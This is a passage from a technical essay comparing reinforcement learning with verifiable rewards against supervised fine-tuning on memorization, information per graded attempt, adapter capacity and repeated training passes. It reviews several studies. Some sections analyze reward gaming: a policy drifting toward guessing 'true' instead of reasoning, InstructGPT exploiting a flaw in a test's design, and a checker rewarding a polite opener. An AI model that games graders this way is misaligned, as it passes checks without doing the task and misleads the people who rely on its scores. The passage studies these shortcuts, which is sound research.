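The contrast with SFT weakens if the dataset contains both right solutions. SFT on equal numbers of A and B gives gradients of +0.3, +0.4 and −0.7, so B, the rarer solution, gains more. With further passes, the policy settles at 50% each. If the dataset instead consists of the starting policy's own successes, about two thirds are A and one third B, and SFT on this fixed dataset settles at those shares. Both versions preserve B better than RL does.

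The first update on those collected successes equals the RL update divided by the pass rate, which gives +0.47, +0.23 and −0.7. The two methods differ only in later updates, because RL keeps drawing new completions. As A becomes more common among them, its lead grows. So fresh sampling makes repeated passes less repetitive, but it also lets one strategy take over.

In *Q&A 3*, Lambert treats SFT on curated answers as the special case of RL in which every weight is positive. He thinks the big difference is RL's negative weights, which let a model learn from its own mistakes. On this view, the second premise is mostly about the usual SFT dataset, which has one answer per prompt, rather than SFT as a method. Adding more answers brings SFT closer to RL, but a dataset can hold only a tiny fraction of the ways to word a long solution, and SFT still trains the model to imitate the wording of the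 ones it has.

### Premise 3: the update fades when the prompt is solved

In the example, the RL gradient on C has size *p*(1 − *p*). It starts at 0.21, peaks near 0.25 when half the completions are correct, and falls to about 0.006 after a hundred updates. The SFT gradient on A also falls, from 0.8 to 0.007, because the model only has to learn to choose one of three completions.

RL and SFT stop at very different points when the written solution is realistic. Suppose every completion for the primes question now ends in 77, and the policy gives each of the 60 tokens in the written solution a probability of 0.95. The RL update is zero, but the SFT loss is still 3.1. Further SFT passes reduce that loss by making the written text more likely at the expense of other wordings, and most of what the policy would learn from them has nothing to do with primes.

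However, the premise also implies that further passes over a solved prompt do little good, as well as little harm. At a pass rate of 99.4%, as in the example after a hundred updates, 91% of groups of 16 contain only right answers. These groups don't change the model, but the developer still pays for the rollouts. Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, lists several teams that select prompts with pass rates of roughly 20% to 80% before training, and notes that Olmo 3, an open model, also filtered out uniform groups during training, as *DAPO* did. A long run with many passes needs some such filtering because more and more of a fixed set of prompts becomes too easy.

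Individual updates also shrink less smoothly than the average update. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are right. The mean grade is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so GRPO gives the one failure an advantage of −0.9375/0.242 = −3.87 and each success +0.26. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the failure would get −0.94. As the pass rate approaches 1, groups with a failure become rare, so the average update shrinks, but each such group still moves the policy noticeably. If the checker has wrongly rejected a right answer, a good completion gets the −3.87.

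Some teams normalize over the whole batch instead, so that a few very easy or very hard prompts don't dominate. If the standard deviation over the batch is 0.4, the same failure gets −2.3. Hernandez and colleagues replace the division with weights that grow exponentially with the grade. With the setting they used for groups of 16, a lone failure would get about −1 and a lone success about +9.4, so nearly solved prompts can no longer produce very large advantages.

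They also measured how much of the total update came from easy prompts, those with pass rates of at least 0.9. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the share was 36.4% with GRPO and 10.0% with their method. On Countdown, a number puzzle with fewer nearly solved prompts, the shares were 9.6% and 5.1%.

With exact checkers, the method scored 75.8% on GSM8K, compared with 73.5% for GRPO, and 58.1% on Countdown, compared with 57.7%. A large shift in the budget thus brought modest gains at best. Contrary to an idealized version of the premise, solved prompts still produce some RL updates, but in these runs the updates seem to have reduced efficiency more than accuracy.

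### A question whose answer can be guessed

All three premises can hold while the model learns the wrong thing. For example, a true-or-false question might ask whether Sally is a vertebrate, given that she is a cat and some general facts about animals. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), a study of step-by-step reasoning, uses questions of this kind. The right answer here is "true". Suppose that 90% of the policy's completions work through the facts, and nine in ten of these are right. The other 10% write "true" immediately, so they always pass.

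The overall pass rate is 91%. A reasoned completion has an average grade of 0.9 and an average advantage of −0.01, while a guess has an advantage of +0.09. If the policy has one logit for each kind of completion, and its reasoning doesn't get more reliable, the exact gradient widens the gap in favour of guessing by

$$0.2\,\pi_{\text{reason}}\,\pi_{\text{guess}}$$

per update, again with a learning rate of 1. After two updates, the share of guesses has risen from 10% to 10.3%. It reaches half after about 66 updates and 90% after about 133. A shortcut that would hardly matter in two passes takes over in a few hundred, without any fault in the checker and with new completions on every visit.

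SFT on a written proof has one advantage here, which is that each pass raises the probability of the reasoning steps as well as the answer, even when answering only "true" would have earned full marks. The model may memorize the proof, but training doesn't reward it for leaving the proof out.

Always guessing "true" works less well on a larger set of questions, because it is wrong for some of them. A model that can tell the questions apart could still memorize each answer, which would work as well for any one question as the guess did for Sally. But a memorized answer helps with only one question, while practice on that question may improve reasoning on all the others. For the same total of 10,000 visits, reasoning therefore has a better chance with a thousand prompts visited ten times each than with ten prompts visited a thousand times each. Experiments are needed to show how far this holds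 for real models, and the extreme case is training on a single prompt.

Held-out questions would expose a memorized answer, but they can miss a shortcut that works on every question of the same design. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* describes such a shortcut in an early version of its test, where the property in the question appeared in exactly one general statement, such as "Every mammal is a vertebrate". A model could find that statement and check whether it contained the word "not", without using the fact that cats are mammals. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, predicted the labels almost perfectly on this version. The test's designers then added a distracting statement, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", so that the search alone no longer gave the answer.

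InstructGPT's result comes from testing a finished model, so it shows only that such shortcuts exist and that a model can score well where they do. They remain a concern with far stronger models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks for them in 3,528 solutions to competition and research-level science problems by eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It uses a separate judge to assess the method, because a correct final answer doesn't reveal how the model reached it. For the same reason, a checker that reads only the final answer can't detect shortcuts during training.

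### Slower memorization and better generalization

Together, the premises give good reason to think that RLVR memorizes any particular text more slowly than SFT on one answer per prompt. The policy rarely trains on the same long text twice, the objective rewards all correct texts equally, and the training signal weakens once the answers are right. The argument is weaker when entropy is low, when the SFT dataset has many written answers per prompt, or when a developer makes many updates with the same rollouts.

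None of this implies that the model has learned a rule that works on new problems, because the expected grade is an average over the training prompts, and a policy that has memorized their answers can score as high as one that can work them out. Lambert presents generalization as something observed in trained models, and calls it "even more remarkable" than learning on the training questions.

Experiments by Xie and colleagues show that training accuracy can rise without a matching gain in test accuracy. They trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 7,500 problems from MATH. With one rollout per question contributing to each update, its accuracy ended at 51% on the training problems and 31% on the test problems. With 64 rollouts it ended at 77% and 37%, so training accuracy rose by 26 points and test accuracy by 6. On GSM8K, with eight rollouts per question, a larger batch raised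 the same model's training accuracy from 87% to 95%, while its test accuracy fell from 64% to 62%.

All of these runs used fresh rollouts. The extra training accuracy could come from memorized answers or from methods that suit the particular training problems, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. Either way, much of the model's gain on its training problems did not carry over to new ones.

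## How much information a graded attempt carries

The fourth premise is that a grade gives the model very little information. A written solution may run to thousands of tokens, but a checker returns only "right" or "wrong". If the premise holds, the model has little to memorize, however often it trains on the same prompt.

### The entropy of a pass rate

Information theory measures information in bits. An outcome with probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and rarer outcomes carry more. At a pass rate of *p*, a grade of 1 carries −log₂ *p* bits and occurs with probability *p*. A grade of 0 carries −log₂(1 − *p*) bits and occurs with probability 1 − *p*. The average is the binary entropy:

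$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 0.5, a grade carries 1 bit, the maximum. At 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits but occurs once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt, the same as at a pass rate of 0.99.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows why this also limits what a rollout can teach. In the policy gradient, a rollout contributes *G*, its log-probability gradient *S* multiplied by its advantage *A*. The policy wrote the completion before the checker ran, so *S* contains no new information about *R*, the rule by which the checker accepts answers. Given everything that happened earlier in training, therefore,

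$$I(G; R) \le H(A)$$

where *I*(*G*; *R*) is the number of bits that the contribution reveals about the rule, and *H*(*A*) is the entropy of the advantage. In a group of 16, all the advantages follow from the 16 grades, so the group carries at most 16 × *H*(*p*) bits. That is 16 bits at a pass rate of 0.5, 7.5 bits at 0.1 and 1.3 bits at 0.01. Partial credit raises the ceiling a little. A grade that counts how many of ten unit tests pass has eleven possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits.

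### Bits in a written solution

For SFT, Thinking Machines Lab assumes about 1 bit per token, a typical loss for a language model on its training text. A 5,000-token demonstration then contains about 5,000 bits, the same amount as 5,000 graded attempts at a pass rate of 0.5 or about 62,000 at a pass rate of 0.01.

The assumption matters a lot. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the 60-token solution to the primes question contains only 4.4 bits, less than one group of 16 attempts can supply at a pass rate of 0.5. The count also measures the information needed to reproduce a text exactly, including arbitrary word choices. A model can learn to add primes from a demonstration without storing most of that information.

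### Training a small adapter

If RL supplies few bits, a small number of trainable parameters should have room for them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this testable. It freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here γ is a fixed scale, and the rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 correction to it has 8,192 trainable parameters. The trained corrections together form an adapter.

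Thinking Machines Lab compared training adapters with training all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for both methods, because adapters need higher ones. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training. With another 8-billion-parameter model and a larger, harder set of mathematics problems, the learning curves for different ranks and for full training were almost identical. In Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model also matched the reward curve of full training over 500 steps.

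In SFT on two large instruction and reasoning datasets, by contrast, low-rank adapters at first learned as fast as full training but then fell behind, with lower ranks falling behind sooner. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the adapters running out of capacity.

The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 completions each, so its grades carried at most 320,000 bits, at one bit each. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store roughly 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits. That would be enough even for the grades from R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts. These experiments therefore show that RL needs no more capacity than a rank-1 adapter has, but they don't show how much less would be enough.

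### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the lower limit. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each frozen weight matrix into its main directions and trains only a short vector *v* that controls how to recombine them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

*U*, Σ and *V* come from the frozen matrix, the *P*ᵢ are fixed random matrices, and *u* is the length of the vector. Many layers can share the same vector, so an adapter for the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

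They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K with both GRPO and SFT. The GRPO runs made three passes with four completions per problem. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best average over three random seeds.

| Trained parameters | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. According to Morris and colleagues, it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL does to reach the same performance.

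The adapter's thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, while the run produced about 90,000 grades. An answer between 0 and 99 takes 6.6 bits to specify, so the adapter could store about 30 of the more than 7,000 training answers. Storing answers in the adapter therefore cannot explain the gain. The adapter could still have made answers already in the frozen weights easier to use, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may already have trained on similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

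The size of the gain is also uncertain. The paper's text gives 76% as the untrained model's score on GSM8K, but its main results table gives 88.2%, taken from another study. If the higher figure is right, RL added about three points, and SFT with 13 parameters made the model worse. The harder tests give stronger evidence that the small adapters helped. After training on difficult mathematics problems, the average score over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained.

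The comparison with SFT changes two things at once, since the SFT texts contain more bits and also come from someone other than the model. Thirteen parameters may be too few to imitate an unfamiliar style, even if they are enough to make the model more accurate in its own style. SFT on the model's own correct completions would separate the two explanations. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on a model's own outputs may work differently. They suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve these problems and mainly learns to change its style, such as by writing longer answers.

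### Measuring what the adapter stores

A small adapter shows how little storage RL needs, but not how much it uses when more is available. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured that use directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They first trained adapters on random token sequences, which a model can only memorize, and found a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. They then trained the same adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, by SFT and by GRPO on 2,000 three-digit additions. Both methods made three passes, and GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt in each pass.

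Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 94% with either method. To measure memorization, the researchers compared how much training raised the probability of the answers to the training additions and to unseen ones, and expressed the difference in bits. They then subtracted the small difference that appeared even when an adapter had trained on other additions. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples and GRPO about 57. SFT therefore memorized more than three times as much for the same accuracy, though both amounts are tiny compared with the adapter's capacity.

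A second experiment hid secret codes, which the model could learn only from training, among ordinary questions about personnel records. When a two-digit code appeared four times in the dataset, and so twelve times over three passes, SFT stored 5.4 of its 6.6 bits. GRPO stored no bits of any code, even those that appeared 64 times. The model made 1,536 attempts at each of those codes under GRPO and guessed right between zero and ten times. It had almost no chance of guessing eight-digit numbers, because a random guess would be right once in a hundred million attempts. SFT stored 23.8 of their 26.4 bits after 16 appearances.

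GRPO did memorize a little on the additions, because the model already produced most of the right answers and each reward reinforced the complete answer. Tan and colleagues conclude that the one-bit limit applies to what GRPO can learn about answers the model doesn't produce, but doesn't prevent it from storing answers the model produces often. They add that longer training could lead GRPO to store more. The experiment made only three passes over easy sums with a half-billion-parameter model, so its results may not hold for hundreds of passes.

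Sparse grades thus protect much better against memorizing long solutions than against memorizing final answers. At a pass rate of 0.1, the grades for a group of 16 attempts can carry 7.5 bits, more than the 6.6 needed to identify an integer from 0 to 99. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) warns that RL over several epochs on the same prompt often leads a model, especially a large one, to memorize the final answer. The post gives no measurements of this, but the bit count is consistent with it.

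### The case that RL is inefficient

Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the same shortage of information can count against RL. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it is graded, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. On long tasks with tools, a rollout may take a million tokens. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict ordinary text, each token supplies about 3 bits for most of the run. Ord estimates that the switch to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

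Hard prompts also lower the information in each grade. Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model assigns probability *p*. Seeing the answer supplies −log₂ *p* bits, while grading a guess supplies *H*(*p*) bits.

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing it | Bits from one graded guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

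SFT supplies most where the model is weakest. RL supplies almost nothing there, so it depends on earlier training to raise the pass rate.

Ord cautions that these ratios compare upper limits, that a model may not absorb all the information available to it, and that some information is worth more than the rest. His best guess is that RL has still done so well because it produces deep but narrow skill, in which case the limited information per attempt would weaken performance on tasks outside the training set.

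Another explanation is that most of the information in a written solution concerns wording, while a grade concerns only success at the task. Morris and colleagues argue that RL can therefore learn effectively with less capacity, because the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many completions. On this account, a few relevant bits can be enough for a pre-trained model to solve the task because it is already close to doing so, but they could not teach a model language from scratch.

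An experiment in *On-Policy Distillation* supports part of each view. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own rollouts, as in RLVR, but a teacher model scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model by RL, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had needed 70. Denser scoring clearly helped, but the number of updates fell only about seven- to tenfold even though each rollout had thousands of scored tokens, so most of the additional bits must have been redundant. The comparison also doesn't account for the work RL had to do to discover a good strategy that the copy could learn from its teacher.

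### Many rollouts or many visits

Because each grade carries little information, developers have reason to visit a prompt many times and to expect less harm from doing so. In SFT, the first pass supplies a demonstration's 5,000 bits, and later passes repeat the same text. RL produces new grades on every visit, but the grades for a group of 16 attempts carry at most 16 bits. At a constant pass rate of 0.5, it would take 313 visits for the grades to carry as much information as the demonstration.

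However, the bits could just as well come from other prompts. The argument therefore supports a need for many rollouts, but it supports a need to repeat prompts only where checkable ones are scarce.

### From few bits to no overfitting

*On-Policy Distillation* describes a student trained on one mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step and a score for every token. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 came close to the teacher's. This suggests that sparse grades are not what makes repetition safe, because if they were, a method with dense scoring should overfit quickly on a single prompt.

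Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, found that a student trained on one prompt kept improving for hundreds of steps, with a learning curve much like that of RLVR on one prompt. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retells the study, a single prompt gave 87% of the improvement from training on about 17,000. Fu, He and colleagues also clustered the student's partial completions, and rollouts from one prompt reached about 66% of the clusters within 100 steps. As in the first premise, fresh rollouts take the model through many different situations even when the prompt stays the same, and a teacher can supply useful corrections in each. Repetition can therefore be safe without sparse grades, though they may still help RLVR.

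A thousand visits to one prompt, with 16 attempts per visit, can supply up to 16,000 bits, three times as many as the 5,000-token demonstration contains. The actual total would be lower because the pass rate rarely stays near 0.5 for long, but it would still be far more than is needed to specify a final answer. Training on a single prompt has in fact led to overfitting, though only after millions of rollouts.

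The grades don't account for everything that moves the weights. The bound covers what an update reveals about the checker, but the direction of the update also depends on which completions were sampled. *On-Policy Distillation* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model got worse at following instructions when trained by SFT on its own unfiltered completions, which contained nothing it didn't already know. This happened at every practical learning rate. The paper suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, and that these small errors accumulate. Chance can also decide between correct solutions in RL. In runs by Lochab and colleagues, one of three equally likely outputs took over even though all three received the same grade.

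A small amount of information can also accompany a very large change in behaviour. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on the same 5,399 hard problems, with eight rollouts per problem in a single epoch. The grades carried at most about 43,000 bits in every run. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. The two highest-ranked adapters failed because their training became unstable, not because they memorized too much. Larger batches or groups did not prevent this at rank 256. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at high rank, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to batch size, learning-rate schedule and other settings.

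A shortage of bits makes it harder for the model to store thousands of separate answers, as the 208-bit adapter illustrates, and so favours learning one rule that works on many prompts. The rule may be a bad one, because it also takes very few bits to learn to open every completion with a polite phrase that the checker rewards, or to guess "true" whenever most answers are true.

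## Experiments on repeated passes with reinforcement learning

Three studies come close to testing whether reinforcement learning requires repeated prompts or merely works despite them. Their training sets range from thousands of problems to a single one.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that its developer had already trained heavily on mathematics. At each step, they filled the batch with 128 copies of one problem, sampled eight completions per copy and made eight updates with the resulting 1,024 rollouts. Other runs used the same settings on 1,209 competition problems or on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The runs lasted up to 2,000 steps, or about two million rollouts, regardless of the number of problems.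 In the table, a visit means one group of eight completions.

| Training problems | Visits per problem in 2,000 steps | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 17.6% |
| 1 (wind on a sail) | 256,000 | 35.0% |
| 1 (geometry) | 256,000 | 35.7% |
| 2 (both of these) | 128,000 | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | about 212 | 35.9% |
| 7,500 | about 34 | 36.7% |

Training on the geometry problem alone raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and training on the set of 1,209 problems raised it by the same amount. Even the larger set went through about 200 passes, well within the range that Lambert describes.

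Two choices make these results look better than they otherwise would. The researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same six tests, which raises every score slightly and hides any later decline. To find the best single problems, they also needed to train on all 1,209 for 500 steps, then rank them by the variance in the model's accuracy on each problem across epochs.

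The ranking mattered little. The researchers trained the model on each of 14 problems separately, taken from the top, middle and bottom of the list. Training on 12 of them raised the MATH500 score to at least 64%. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, one of which had a wrong reference answer. The problem's subject also mattered little. Training on one geometry problem improved the model's algebra and number theory as well as its geometry.

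In the top-ranked problem, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the task is to find the speed that produces a certain pressure. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset gives 12.8 because of a rounding error. Of 128 samples from the untrained model, 57.8% gave 12.7 and only 6.3% gave 12.8. The policy had to answer 12.8 to earn a grade of 1, and within 100 steps it did so almost every time. Its scores on other problems had roughly doubled, even though it had memorized a slightly wrong answer.

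### Improvement after saturation

Training accuracy on the single problem saturated before step 100, but test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, the six-test average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. They did not see it when training on 1,209 problems. In that run, test scores stopped improving at about step 1,000, after a little over 100 passes, though training accuracy was still rising at step 2,000.

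The third premise predicts that updates fade once the policy solves a prompt. Changes continued after step 100 partly because the policy still made occasional mistakes. A small entropy bonus in the loss, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, caused these mistakes. If 99.5% of the 1,024 rollouts in a step are right, about five are wrong, and most of these are the only failure in their group. Each lone failure gets a large negative advantage, here −2.65.

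Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the solved problem then works as a safeguard, because the entropy bonus pushes the model to try new ways of writing and the grades penalize those that lead to a wrong answer on the sail problem. Their comparisons fit this hypothesis. Without the entropy bonus, test scores barely improved after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added another 0.8.

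Overfitting appeared very late. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million rollouts, the model's completions for it began to mix the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. The same happened with the geometry problem after about 1,800 steps. Completions for test problems stayed readable, and accuracy on MATH500 was 74.0% at step 1,860. The gibberish fits the second premise, because the checker gives a 1 to any text that ends in 12.8. Once nearly every rollout earned that grade, there was little to stop the entropy bonus from making the wording more random.

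The size of these late gains depends on the measure. On MATH500, the sail run had reached 69.8% by step 60. About 34 of the 38 points it gained therefore came from the first 61,000 rollouts, and the next 1,800 steps added only four. A developer training on one problem could have stopped early and kept most of the benefit on this test.

### Which part of the training did the work

Late improvement after early saturation resembles grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training data and much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new cases. Grokking depends strongly on regularization such as weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. To check for grokking, Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem with different combinations of the four terms in their loss. They also replaced the reference answer.

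| Terms in the loss | Reference answer | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 12.8 | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Policy gradient | 12.8 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL penalty | 12.8 | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| All four, including the entropy bonus | 12.8 | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Entropy bonus | 12.8 | 63.4% | 8.8% |
| All four | 12.7 | 73.4% | 17.9% |
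| All four | 4 | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| All four | 929,725 | 64.4% | 9.6% |

The policy gradient alone produced nearly all of the gain. Weight decay and the KL penalty made almost no difference, so the gain is not an example of grokking. Tripling the weight of the entropy bonus lowered the scores slightly, to 73.6% and 15.4%.

The most surprising result comes from training with the entropy bonus alone, because it uses no grades. Twenty steps raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 63.4%, but further training soon reduced accuracy to zero as the model's output became random. The bonus had little effect on the harder AIME problems, whereas the policy gradient about doubled the score.

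A wrong reference answer did more harm when the model sometimes produced it than when it never did. The untrained model sometimes writes 4 for the sail problem, so training with 4 as the reference answer could reward that mistake until the model made it every time, and MATH500 ended at 57.0%. The model never guesses 929,725, so with that reference answer it earned no rewards, and the result was about the same as with the entropy bonus alone. Training with the correct answer, 12.7, did no better than training with the original reference answer, 12.8.

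### How much of the gain is format

The untrained model often failed for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. Only 60% of its MATH500 completions contained a boxed answer, and about 40% ended in repetition. Training on a single problem is enough to teach a model to finish its answer and box it.

To measure the effect of format correction, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for giving any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. With the sail problem, this raised the MATH500 score to 65.4% and the six-test average to 29.2%, compared with 72.8% and 35.0% for rewarding the reference answer. Format correction could therefore account for about 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. The shares were similar for the 1,209 problems, so they are not specific to training on one problem.

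Several of the single problems seem to have taught the model little beyond the answer format. Training on one number theory problem produced its best MATH500 score, 64.0%, after 20 steps, about the same as rewarding format alone. Training on only the last step of the sail problem, finding the cube root of 2,048, gave an average score of 30.0%, 1.3 points above the format reward on the larger set. Wang and colleagues think the full problem works better because it takes several steps of reasoning and leaves more room for exploration.

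Some of the remaining gain looks like better mathematics. The share of MATH500 completions with a boxed answer reached 97% by step 60 and then fell slightly, while accuracy rose by another four points. A language-model judge that accepted a correct answer anywhere in the text, boxed or not, gave almost the same accuracy as the boxed-answer grading at every stage, rising from 35.8% at the start to 74.6% at step 1,860. So the model was not just boxing answers it had already been giving.

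### Other starting models

Whether training on one problem works as well as training on 1,209 depends on the model. The table gives the average score over the same six tests, with the sail problem as the single training example.

| Starting model | Before | 1 problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
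| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |

Training on one problem comes closest to matching training on the full set when the problem was selected using that same model's training history. On models that lack Qwen's extra mathematical training, or that already reason at length, one problem gives about three fifths of the full set's gain. Training on sixteen problems closes most of the remaining gap for the Qwen-based models, bringing Qwen2.5-1.5B to 21.0% and the DeepSeek model to 47.9%.

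Meta's Llama model gained little from any training set, and nearly all its runs began to decline before step 200. Ten steps with the entropy bonus alone raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 47.8%, higher than training on the sail problem (45.8%) or on all 1,209 problems (43.2%). The DeepSeek model also declined after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer when trained on four or sixteen. Tolerance for this much repetition therefore depends on more than RLVR.

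### A fixed total and fewer distinct problems

Tan and colleagues tested repetition at more ordinary levels. They kept the total number of problem visits in a run constant and varied the reuse factor τ:

$$D_{\text{unique}} \times \tau = D_{\text{total}}$$

Each run drew its own random subset of mathematics problems, ordered it from easy to hard, and went through it τ times in that order. With 50,000 total visits, about the size of their full training set, τ = 25 would leave 2,000 distinct problems and τ = 100 would leave 500. They measured the final error rate on 500 held-out problems of the same kind.

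The researchers found no significant loss of accuracy up to a reuse factor of 25, but at 100 the model overfitted. The pattern was the same for a base model and for one already tuned to follow instructions, and they concluded that the total amount of training matters more than the number of distinct problems. Repeats of the same configuration in their main runs had a standard deviation of up to about 1.5 percentage points, so repetition could have reduced accuracy by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

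These results suggest that RLVR tolerates repeated passes over the same problems but does not need them. If RLVR had to revisit problems to learn from them, the runs with a repetition factor of 25 should have done better than those with fresh problems, and they did not.

The limit of 100 passes seems to contradict the single-problem runs, which repeated their problem far more times without harm. One difference is that Tan and colleagues measured the model at the end of each run, while Wang and colleagues picked the best saved version. Wang and colleagues' run on 1,209 problems stopped improving after about 100 passes and later began to decline, which agrees fairly well with Tan's limit. Wang and colleagues also used an entropy bonus, which may have delayed overfitting, and Tan and colleagues list no such bonus. Neither study supports a single safe number of passes for all settings.

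### Eight problems chosen at random

In the third study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on random, rather than carefully selected, sets of 8 to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they removed the problems it solved in all or none of 16 attempts, then sampled evenly across the remaining levels of difficulty. With 8 problems and 64 prompts per step, each problem appeared eight times in every step.

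They define saturation as the first step at which the average training grade reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. The table shows results for training on eight problems, with gains in percentage points on one test from the same domain.

| Model | Training problems | Test | Saturation step | Visits per problem by then | Gain before saturation | Further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | MATH500 | 302 | 2,416 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
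| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | MATH500 | 170 | 1,360 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | MATH500 | 55 | 440 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | SCP-Hard | 268 | 2,144 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | SCP-Hard | 61 | 488 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graphs | Largest Island | 150 | 1,200 | 19.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graphs | Largest Island | 29 | 232 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

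At step 302, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had trained on each of its eight problems about 2,400 times, compared with about nine times each in the run on 2,048 problems. The run on the larger set scored 1.1 points lower on average on the two main mathematics tests. This is the clearest case in the three studies of thousands of passes over a small set matching a handful of passes over a large one at the same total number of prompt visits. No one had selected the eight problems for their effect on training.

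With Llama, the same comparison is less fair to larger problem sets. The eight-problem run saturated at step 55, when training on more problems had brought little benefit in mathematics. But the larger runs kept improving after that, so fewer prompts with more visits gave worse results. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama needs at least 512 problems to generalize well.

Most improvement came before saturation, unlike the late gains that Wang and colleagues emphasize. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Eight problems take longer to master than one, so more of the learning happens before the training grade levels off, and the later study's objective has no entropy bonus. The figure of −1.9 for Llama is puzzling, because the paper defines the further gain as the best score from saturation onwards minus the score at saturation, which cannot be negative. The best score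 may have been taken only from checkpoints after saturation.

### Right answers from unsupported reasoning

Llama reached a perfect training grade faster than Qwen but learned less that carried over to new problems. Its completions were more varied than Qwen's, which suggests that the weaker carryover was not caused by completions becoming too similar. To measure variety, Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort each problem's completions into groups with similar reasoning, then calculated how evenly the completions were spread across the groups.

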